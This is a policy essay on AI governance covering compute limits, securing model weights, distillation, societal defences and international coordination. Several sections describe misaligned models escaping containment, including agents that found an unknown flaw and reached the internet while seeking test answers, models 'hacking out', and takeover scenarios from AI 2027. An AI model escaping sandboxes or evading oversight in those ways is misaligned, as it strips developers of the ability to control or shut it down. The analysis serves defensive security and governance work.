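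Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that restricting what an AI system can know and do matters more than limiting its intelligence. In the paper's simulation, agents search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses but can't make the tests run faster. When tests were slow, as with physical experiments, even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests were fast. In the fast setting, requiring authorisation at certain steps cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

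Those results support requiring human approval before agents can use laboratories and other dangerous equipment. They are a weaker argument against limiting capability, because the simulation assumes that agents cannot evade the approval requirement. A misaligned system's intelligence would be dangerous partly because it could help the system do so. Luuk also concedes that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

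### Scarce chips and the replacement of people

If humans lose influence because AI does their work more cheaply, limits on computing power could slow the process by making AI more expensive to use. A bank that has to compete for scarce chips may keep its loan officers for a few more years, which leaves workers some bargaining power. However, the limits would have to apply to running models, and most proposals concentrate on training. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, people would keep access to current AI applications, so companies could go on replacing staff with existing models for decades.

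Limits on running models would also be hard to define. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents benefit from chips with faster memory and better connections as well as more operations per second, so a limit on operations per second would miss much of the growth.

The greater danger is that scarcity would strengthen whoever already holds the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their combined share rose without any general limit on compute. A limit that froze existing holdings would protect these companies from new competitors and let them charge more. If the government issued the permits, it could reward its supporters, and a remote off switch in every chip would give whoever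 controlled it power over anyone who depended on AI. Scarce chips would also make Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with an oil state more apt, because a government that controlled them could collect most of its revenue from a few data centres.

Sastry and colleagues suggest restricting controls to industrial-scale computing, reviewing them regularly and adding legal safeguards. They also discuss redistributing computing power within and between countries. Public data centres could help universities and small companies, and perhaps let a poorer country run services without depending on a foreign supplier. They would be less help to an employee replaced by AI, since cheap access to a model doesn't restore the bargaining power that came from being needed. Whether compute limits help under this threat model therefore depends mostly on who allocates the chips. People who fear a fast takeover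 rarely treat that as the main issue.

### Rivals with their own supply

In a multipolar world, high costs and export controls can reduce the number of competitors at the frontier. Fewer competitors would find it easier to agree on safety rules, and each would have less reason to fear an unknown rival. So far the controls have limited China's computing power more than the capabilities of its models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The best open-weight model is Chinese and lags the frontier by three months, which also suggests that a large advantage in chips has produced only a short lead.

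The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, but it has found this difficult. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As memory production grows, the chips' weaker performance becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

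On those figures, export controls can work for several more years before an independent Chinese supply undermines them. Selling China more chips might slow the development of that supply by reducing Chinese companies' need for it, but would also strengthen Chinese developers now. The choice depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Someone who expects it by 2028 has good reason to prefer strict controls, while someone who expects it in 2040 should worry more about losing a supply chain through which outsiders can count and limit chips. Separate supply chains would also make it harder for the two countries to verify a later agreement.

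Some multipolar dangers require little computing power. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised military AI can pose major risks with few chips. The automatic retaliation systems in Critch's flash war scenario could probably run on hardware that any large state already owns. The danger comes from connecting them to weapons.

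## Protecting model weights from theft and escape

Limits on computing power mostly affect who can train a frontier model, but someone who copies a finished model can skip the training. Weight security means keeping a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, on computers that the developer controls.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the copy, the thief needs only some chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which they might infer from the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove most safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) points out, and the developer can't monitor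 the copy or switch it off.

Unauthorised use of a model is easier to stop than theft of its weights. In early 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to access Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model if they had taken its weights.

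Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, as the think tank IAPS notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy it over a connection of one gigabit a second in under two hours. If the developer's hardware limited outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, copying the model would take two and a half years.

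A company that sells access to its model can't set the limit that low. Suppose 10,000 copies each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. Customers then receive two megabytes a second, enough to carry the weights out in less than five days. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice. If the limit left only 1% of capacity spare, a thief who used only that 1% would need about 15 months. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt legitimate work.

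### Keeping thieves out and models in

The same barriers can stop a misaligned model from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes the theft of weights and its own models "hacking out" as risks it must now handle together. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both measures would hinder both a foreign spy and a misaligned model.

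An outside attacker has to break in first, and every attempt may raise an alarm. An employee who works with the weights is already past many of the barriers, and the early steps of a theft may look like ordinary work. A misaligned model is in much the same position, except that thousands of copies may be working inside the company at once. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call misaligned models a distinct form of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states. They say the defences against spies and misaligned models overlap substantially, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI.

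That gap will matter more as AI takes over security work, because a misaligned model could be guarding copies of itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to do most of this work soon, including defending against other models.

A model can also cause harm outside the company while its weights stay where they are. This seems to have happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account from that month, the test environment had one restricted link to the outside, for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that link and worked their way to the internet. OpenAI mentions no copying of weights, so the incident was a failure of containment, not a theft. But it also raises concerns about weight security, because a barrier that agents can cross while looking for test answers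 might not stop a model that is trying to escape.

In Anthropic's own incidents that summer, an outside evaluator had accidentally left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

### Five levels of security

The RAND report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

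| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
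| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, except those serving customers, and eight layers |

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Insiders are difficult to stop partly because they may already have access through some of the layers of defense. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. An administrator who holds the keys to six of the eight layers has to get through only the other two, so the chance of success rises from 0.4% to 25%.

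In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that some of the necessary measures might take five years. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where developers stand

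Developers seldom say publicly which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit effort behind the draft standard, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. Google DeepMind's April 2026 safety framework sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement.

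Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it can't guarantee how effective its protections will be against future attackers. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends roughly SL4 for every developer whose models can automate the work of top research teams, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level if its competitors don't. Its old policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that pausing while others continue could let less careful companies set the pace of AI development.

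This argument has some force for security, because a spy who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one elsewhere. Suppose three companies have comparable models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 49%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, the combined risk falls only to 37%. But a company whose model is far ahead can't use this argument, because spies can't get an equivalent from anyone else.

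OpenAI strengthened its isolation after the Hugging Face attack, so that breaking one part of a research system should no longer be enough to reach the internet. To do this, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models also uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

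The SL5 Task Force has produced the most detailed plan for the highest security level. Its draft is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The most sensitive weights would sit in isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved software. The enclaves would be part of a larger network with no outside connections. Physical limits on outgoing data would still work if other defences failed. Nobody could carry out critical operations alone.

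This would suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research better than one that serves millions of customers. It could also make training one model across distant data centres impractical. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data. They also say that current commercial chips don't meet SL5's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some protections.

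In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the models most worth stealing will exist a year or more before the security designed to protect them.

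### Copying a model without taking its weights

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". They collect answers to many questions, then adjust the student's weights to make

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

as small as possible, where x is a question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives that token. The student learns to answer as the teacher would. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper ones.

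Weight security can't stop a competitor from training its own model on a company's model's answers, because the company sells those answers. This process, called distillation, can also take little compute. By the usual approximation, training a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of answers takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one six-thousandth of the compute needed to train the 400-billion-parameter model from scratch. However, the student must already be a good model, and it learns only what the answers reveal, while a thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once.

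Between February and September 2026, Anthropic detected distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The laboratories used networks of fake accounts and bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Some also tried to extract Claude's normally hidden reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among them. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence, but OpenAI and Google have also reported such attacks.

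Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access therefore seems to work better against distillation than guarding the weights does, though it excludes most customers.

Competitors can also take algorithmic ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee can pass on such an improvement in a conversation, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent this. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole method, which slows research.

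### What a secure lead is worth

In a fast takeover, weight security mainly gives people more time. A company with a six-month lead can spend some of it testing its model, but a theft would erase the lead immediately. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an earlier model, Agent-2, which helps keep the race close. Containment also matters because people can switch off a misaligned model only while they control every copy. But the misaligned model in *AI 2027*, Agent-4, never has to escape, because the company lets it design its successor. The extra time helps only if people use it to discover that the model is misaligned and then act on that.

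Weight security does little to prevent gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments legally pay for the systems that replace people. Controls on insiders could help a little if they also apply to the people in charge. Anthropic recommends restricting what even a company's chief executive can do with models that automate research, which would make it harder for a few people to use such a model to gain power.

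In a multipolar world, good security preserves the leader's advantage. Some argue this is stabilising because a leader who isn't afraid of theft can slow down, and fewer reckless groups will have the strongest models. Others argue that a secure lead frightens everyone else. A government may try to sabotage a rival's model if it can't steal it and expects it to decide the balance of power. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to acquire models that automate research or to stop rivals from having them.

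Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the leader does with its lead. A leader that slows down and lets others verify that it has gives them less reason to attack. Anthropic's policy takes a step in this direction by saying that developers bound by a credible shared safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority. Such a strategy could discourage a rival state from attacking, but it would have no effect on a misaligned model.

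Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies is pointless, and guarding a different model with similar abilities achieves almost as little. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed ones, so even perfect security for a newly released closed model would keep its abilities scarce for only about three months. Security is worth more for unreleased models that are further ahead.

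Publishing model weights also helps some defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked parts of the analysis. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Security against outside scrutiny

Letting outsiders examine a model adds to the people who could leak it, and any detail a company publishes about its defences could help an attacker. But secrecy hides weak defences and dangerous models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and barred its researchers from using it. That made another escape less likely, but it probably also explains why METR couldn't question the main model when it investigated. Dividing knowledge among employees has a similar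 drawback, since a potential whistleblower may see too little to recognise a danger.

Anthropic publishes redacted security plans and gives the full versions to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Many insiders can therefore notice a broken promise, but all of them have ties to the company. Anthropic has also committed to hosting independent evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. These evaluators could study a model closely inside a secure building without taking a copy away. They would also need freedom to report their findings, which could be contentious, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees suggests.

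Outside auditors could also certify that a company meets a security level without publishing how it does so. They would need an agreed standard. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop whose agenda included a RAND standard for SL3 and the Task Force's work on SL5. Gekker and colleagues also call for audit protocols. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from their advice. This conflict of interest doesn't invalidate the case for audits, but governments should be careful about letting firms that sell audits write the rules.

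A technical approach would let outsiders check a model without having its weights. Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If outsiders could trust such a tool, an evaluator or a rival government could confirm that the model it tested was the one in use. The tool would not reveal whether the developer had a stronger, undisclosed model.

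## Defences in computer security, biology and infrastructure

Guarding a model's weights doesn't help once anyone can download them. People can still limit the harm from such a model by fixing software flaws, making biological weapons harder to obtain and preparing power grids to recover from attacks. These defences work outside the AI system, so they don't depend on who controls it.

A misaligned AI acting by itself and a terrorist who uses AI would need many of the same things. Both would have to break into computers through software flaws, get materials from laboratories and suppliers, or disable the equipment that runs the power grid. Blocking one of these routes hinders both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped through an unknown software flaw, which a human hacker could also have used.

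In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect defences against misuse to protect against misalignment too, and they want most of those defences outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is selling something from one who is tricking an employee into revealing a password. An email filter or a well-trained employee can still stop the trick.

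Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide such measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes people less likely to attempt an attack, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage when one does. For a single kind of attack,

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × damage.

Halving each of the three factors cuts the expected harm to an eighth. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep making such changes as new risks appear.

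Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed something similar in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin calls it "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defensive or decentralised, among other things. It aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, so that safety doesn't depend on a central authority deciding whom to trust.

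### Four steps to a safer program

To protect users from a flaw in a program, someone has to find it and report it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then check the report and write a fix, which every user has to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a working method of using it.

AI helps defenders much less than attackers unless defenders speed up fixing flaws and installing the fixes, as well as finding the flaws. As an invented example, suppose defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, 10 to report and check it, 70 to fix it and 60 to install the fix, for a total of 170 days. If AI finds the flaw in one day, they still need 141 days. An attacker who used to need 30 days to find the flaw and 30 to write the exploit might do both in two days with AI.

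Experience gives some grounds for optimism. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the programs they were testing. In the early days of the internet, though, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

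### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, is a recent test of all four steps. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the reported problems, a developer noticed signs of another. If a request hit PHP's memory limit while PHP was still preparing data, PHP could keep the half-prepared data and later treat it as valid.

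Nobody knew how to exploit this flaw, and every proposed fix had a drawback. One would have broken older programs, another would have made servers easier to overload, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons. The security team worked by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *A structural failure*. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes the delay to the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

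AI-assisted research ended the argument by showing the danger was real. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way for someone with no password to run their own code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. The Foundation made the fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October. Large web hosts received it first so they could protect much of the internet before attackers learned the details.

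Information about two critical flaws leaked shortly before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. The flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC. About five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The Foundation says Chainguard, a software distributor, then released the fix early, which allowed attackers to study it. PHP brought its own release forward to 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

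Installing the fix was the next problem. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. It also cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, of which at least 758,000 (about 15%) were running versions too old to receive the fix. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get it.

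The mass break-ins that many experts feared did not follow. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Attackers did get into decoy servers that researchers had set up to watch them. The security specialist Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that no real breach had come to light and that the publicly available exploits didn't seem to work. On 4 November, Tom's Hardware ran *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) with a headline saying that the exploit "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with these reports.

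Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the good outcome partly to private sharing of the fix and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Defenders can share fixes privately again, but they can't count on flaws being hard to exploit. A third flaw became public on 23 October, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. News of phpAfterShell, a flaw that revived the October line of attack, came four days later.

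In this case the slowest steps were agreeing on a fix and installing it. AI may also be slowing the checking of reports. Between July and October the PHP team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A team member has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Paying more people to check and fix flaws might therefore protect more websites than another tool for finding them.

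### From DNA orders to clean air

AI can give someone information about biological weapons, but making one also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Defenders can intervene at each of these points. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can check customers' identities and compare their orders with lists of dangerous sequences.

In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, tested this screening by using AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. Screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's suppliers before publishing, and updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The result shows that defenders can fix a weakness in screening before most attackers know about it. But nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed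 designs would have been dangerous. Screening also can't stop orders placed with companies that don't use it.

If screening fails, disease surveillance can help detect an outbreak sooner. Health agencies can test patients and sewage for unusual microbes. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are an eighth as many cases. Early detection helps only if officials act on it, and they may hesitate to close schools over a handful of infections.

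Protective equipment and clean indoor air don't require anyone to identify the disease first. Good masks can keep hospital staff and power-station crews at work during an epidemic. For diseases that spread through the air, a standard model gives a person's chance of infection in a shared room as

P = 1 − e^(−D),

where D is the dose of infectious particles, on a scale where a dose of 1 gives a 63% chance. The dose is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. Quadrupling that supply through ventilation or filters therefore cuts the chance from 63% to 22%. The model assumes evenly mixed air, so it understates the risk to someone sitting next to an infected person. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary flu, which makes it worth having even if nobody ever uses AI to make a weapon.

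### Running a power grid without its computers

Operators of power grids and water systems can isolate the computers that control pumps and switches from the internet so that hackers can't reach them through it, or at least limit which other computers can send them commands. But isolation makes it harder for engineers to monitor equipment remotely, and a single forgotten connection can undo it.

Operators also need a way to run their systems by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and an American electricity-industry group. That worked because the switches had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. A company that automates its substations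 and dismisses those crews saves money but loses this way of restoring power.

Recovery drills show whether the fallback works. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid. Restarting is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start, so operators must begin with the few that don't and reconnect the rest in the right order. Backups also need to differ. If two generators fail independently, each with a 5% chance, both fail 0.25% of the time. But if an attacker can disable both through the same software flaw, the second generator adds no protection against that attack.

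### Resilience or restricted access?

Governments could instead try to keep dangerous AI out of attackers' hands, a policy that Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would gain "at most a few months". Nuclear treaties can control enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities scarce.

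Another objection to nonproliferation is that it relies on one barrier. A stolen model or a much cheaper training method could give many attackers access at once, and a country that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences ready. Resilience spreads the work of defence among software companies, hospitals, DNA suppliers and others, so one failure does less damage.

Current figures broadly support the estimate of a few months. Sebastian Raschka's figure of three months is for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

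Supporters of restrictions can answer that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. PHP published a fix 71 days after Calif's report. If a closed model finds a flaw and an open-weight model can find it three months later, a fix that takes 71 days leaves defenders about 20 days to install it. A lag of six to seven months leaves roughly four months. That could be enough for large web hosts, but it wouldn't help the owner of an old router that will never receive the fix.

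Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They call efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient. That project gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model for finding flaws. They object more strongly to governments licensing models and banning open-weight releases. Because AI keeps improving, officials would have to keep extending such controls, and Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters to say where they would stop.

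Some attacks may favour the attacker however much defenders spend, which is a harder problem for resilience. A government can't get a vaccine to millions of people overnight the way a software company can send a fix to millions of computers. Someone who releases a contagious disease needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect whole populations. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must first complete many difficult steps, any of which defenders can block. That is a good reason to improve screening now. But until those defences exist, the case for restricting access is stronger in biology than in computer security, because a mistake could kill millions of people before anyone could correct it.

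### An attacker far more capable than its defenders

In a fast takeover, defenders might face an attacker that can find routes they haven't thought of. Suppose a system has 100 ways in and defenders have blocked 95. An attacker that tries five at random has about a 23% chance of finding an open one, while an attacker that can work out which five are open will always get in. Blocking four more cuts the first attacker's chance to 5% but hardly slows the second.

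In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project compares a much more capable AI system to a national intelligence agency. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but an agency determined to reach one person can tamper with that person's phone. Intelligence agencies themselves don't rely on computer security alone. They also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for an enemy, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

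A superintelligent system might not need to break in. In *AI 2027*, people willingly give Agent-5 the access that security measures were supposed to deny it. Defences are more useful earlier, against systems that can cause serious harm but still make mistakes. If a weaker misaligned system has to defeat several barriers, its developer has more chances to notice the attempt and shut it down.

### When nothing is attacked

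Patches and DNA screening do almost nothing about a gradual loss of control, in which organisations choose to give decisions to AI. Bernardi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own measures, which are political choices about who should decide. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes decisions until AI systems have proved trustworthy, require people to oversee those decisions, and remove harmful AI decision-makers much as antitrust agencies break up companies.

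Defenders' use of AI could add to the problem. Some attacks take only minutes, too little time for people to stop them, so companies might let AI run their security. Manual fallback could reduce the problem, because a grid operator that keeps trained crews for emergencies also has people who could take over if the public wanted less automation.

### Making attacks less worthwhile among rivals

Defences help most in a multipolar world, where many groups have dangerous tools and nobody can disarm them all. A rational attacker compares the expected gain with the cost. If success is worth $10 million to the attacker, an attempt costs $2 million and the chance of success is 50%, attacking gains $3 million on average. If better defences reduce the chance to 10%, attacking loses $1 million on average. The defender doesn't need to know which rival is considering an attack, and rivals that aren't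 considering one lose nothing.

Many defences also benefit competitors. A fix for PHP protects servers in China as well as the United States, and containing an outbreak makes it less likely to spread to other countries. This makes such defences easier to share than research that improves AI models. But a defence can look threatening when only one side has it. A country that secretly vaccinated its population against a rare disease might appear to be preparing to use it as a weapon. Sharing the vaccine would reduce that suspicion.

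Isolation and manual controls could also help prevent the flash war in Critch's essay if they gave officers time to check an alarm before anyone retaliated. But a military that expects a faster enemy may refuse that delay. Hardening computers would not stop Critch's Production Web, because its companies displace people through lawful trade.

### Why governments still spend too little

Much of the benefit of security work goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose 1,000 companies use a piece of free software, and $10 million of security work on it would save them $100,000 each on average, with no company saving more than $1 million. Together they would save $100 million, but no company has a reason to pay for the work alone. Whittaker describes a similar problem with PHP, where large technology companies don't pay their share and bug reports increase while the number of contributors stays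 about the same. Governments can solve this by collecting money from everyone, but they face the same problem with each other, since other countries benefit from the fixes too.

Successful prevention is also hard to see. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted to the PHP emergency, which passed without mass break-ins. The question is fair because the flaws were harder to exploit than many people feared. But a good response and an exaggerated threat can both end with few break-ins, so a politician who pays for defences may get little credit.

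Kapoor and Narayanan give a more political explanation. Resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local governments to change how they work. Restricting AI companies may need only a presidential order, and it puts the burden on the businesses that created the danger. Because policies can be blocked at so many points in the US government, the simpler option looks attractive even when it would achieve less. They note that the government has yet to take concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits.

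Bernardi and colleagues add that people can understand a danger for decades before acting on it, as they did with smoking. Better measurement might shorten that delay. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope with advanced AI. For computer security, a government could start by publishing how many days hospitals and public agencies take to install urgent fixes.

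## International coordination built before a crisis

A government can pay for software fixes or stockpile masks on its own, but it can't switch off copies of a dangerous model running in other countries. To get those copies shut down, its officials need to know whom to call, and the people who answer need to understand the warning, believe it and have the authority to act.

Governments can prepare for an AI crisis without agreeing on any limit on AI. They can exchange contacts, settle what counts as a serious incident, promise to notify each other, and develop ways to check each other's claims. These preparations give them the capacity to coordinate. The draft treaties to slow or halt AI development would go further by committing governments to particular limits.

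People who disagree about limits on AI can both want countries to build the capacity to coordinate before a crisis. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a free-market think tank, supports crisis channels between the United States and China but opposes enforceable limits, arguing that they would let other countries catch up. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the same U.S.-China talks to explore pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development.

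The capacity for international coordination is arguably robust because every threat model requires several governments to act together at some point. In a fast takeover, they might have to disconnect a model from data centres in many countries within days. Under gradual loss of control, they would need common rules so that countries that kept people in important jobs didn't lose business to those that replaced them with AI. In a multipolar crisis, two governments might have minutes to find out whether an attack was deliberate or a malfunction. But these tasks need different preparations, since a telephone line that could stop a flash war would do little to help governments agree on rules for automation.

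### Ten players and a hidden threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster, with climate change in mind. In their 2012 experiment, students played in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of what they would give.

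When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, did not stop them from cooperating. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

The incentives explain why. If players know the threshold and the pool holds 149 chips, one more chip costs at most €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, an extra chip within that range is worth on average

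15/R + 0.05 euros

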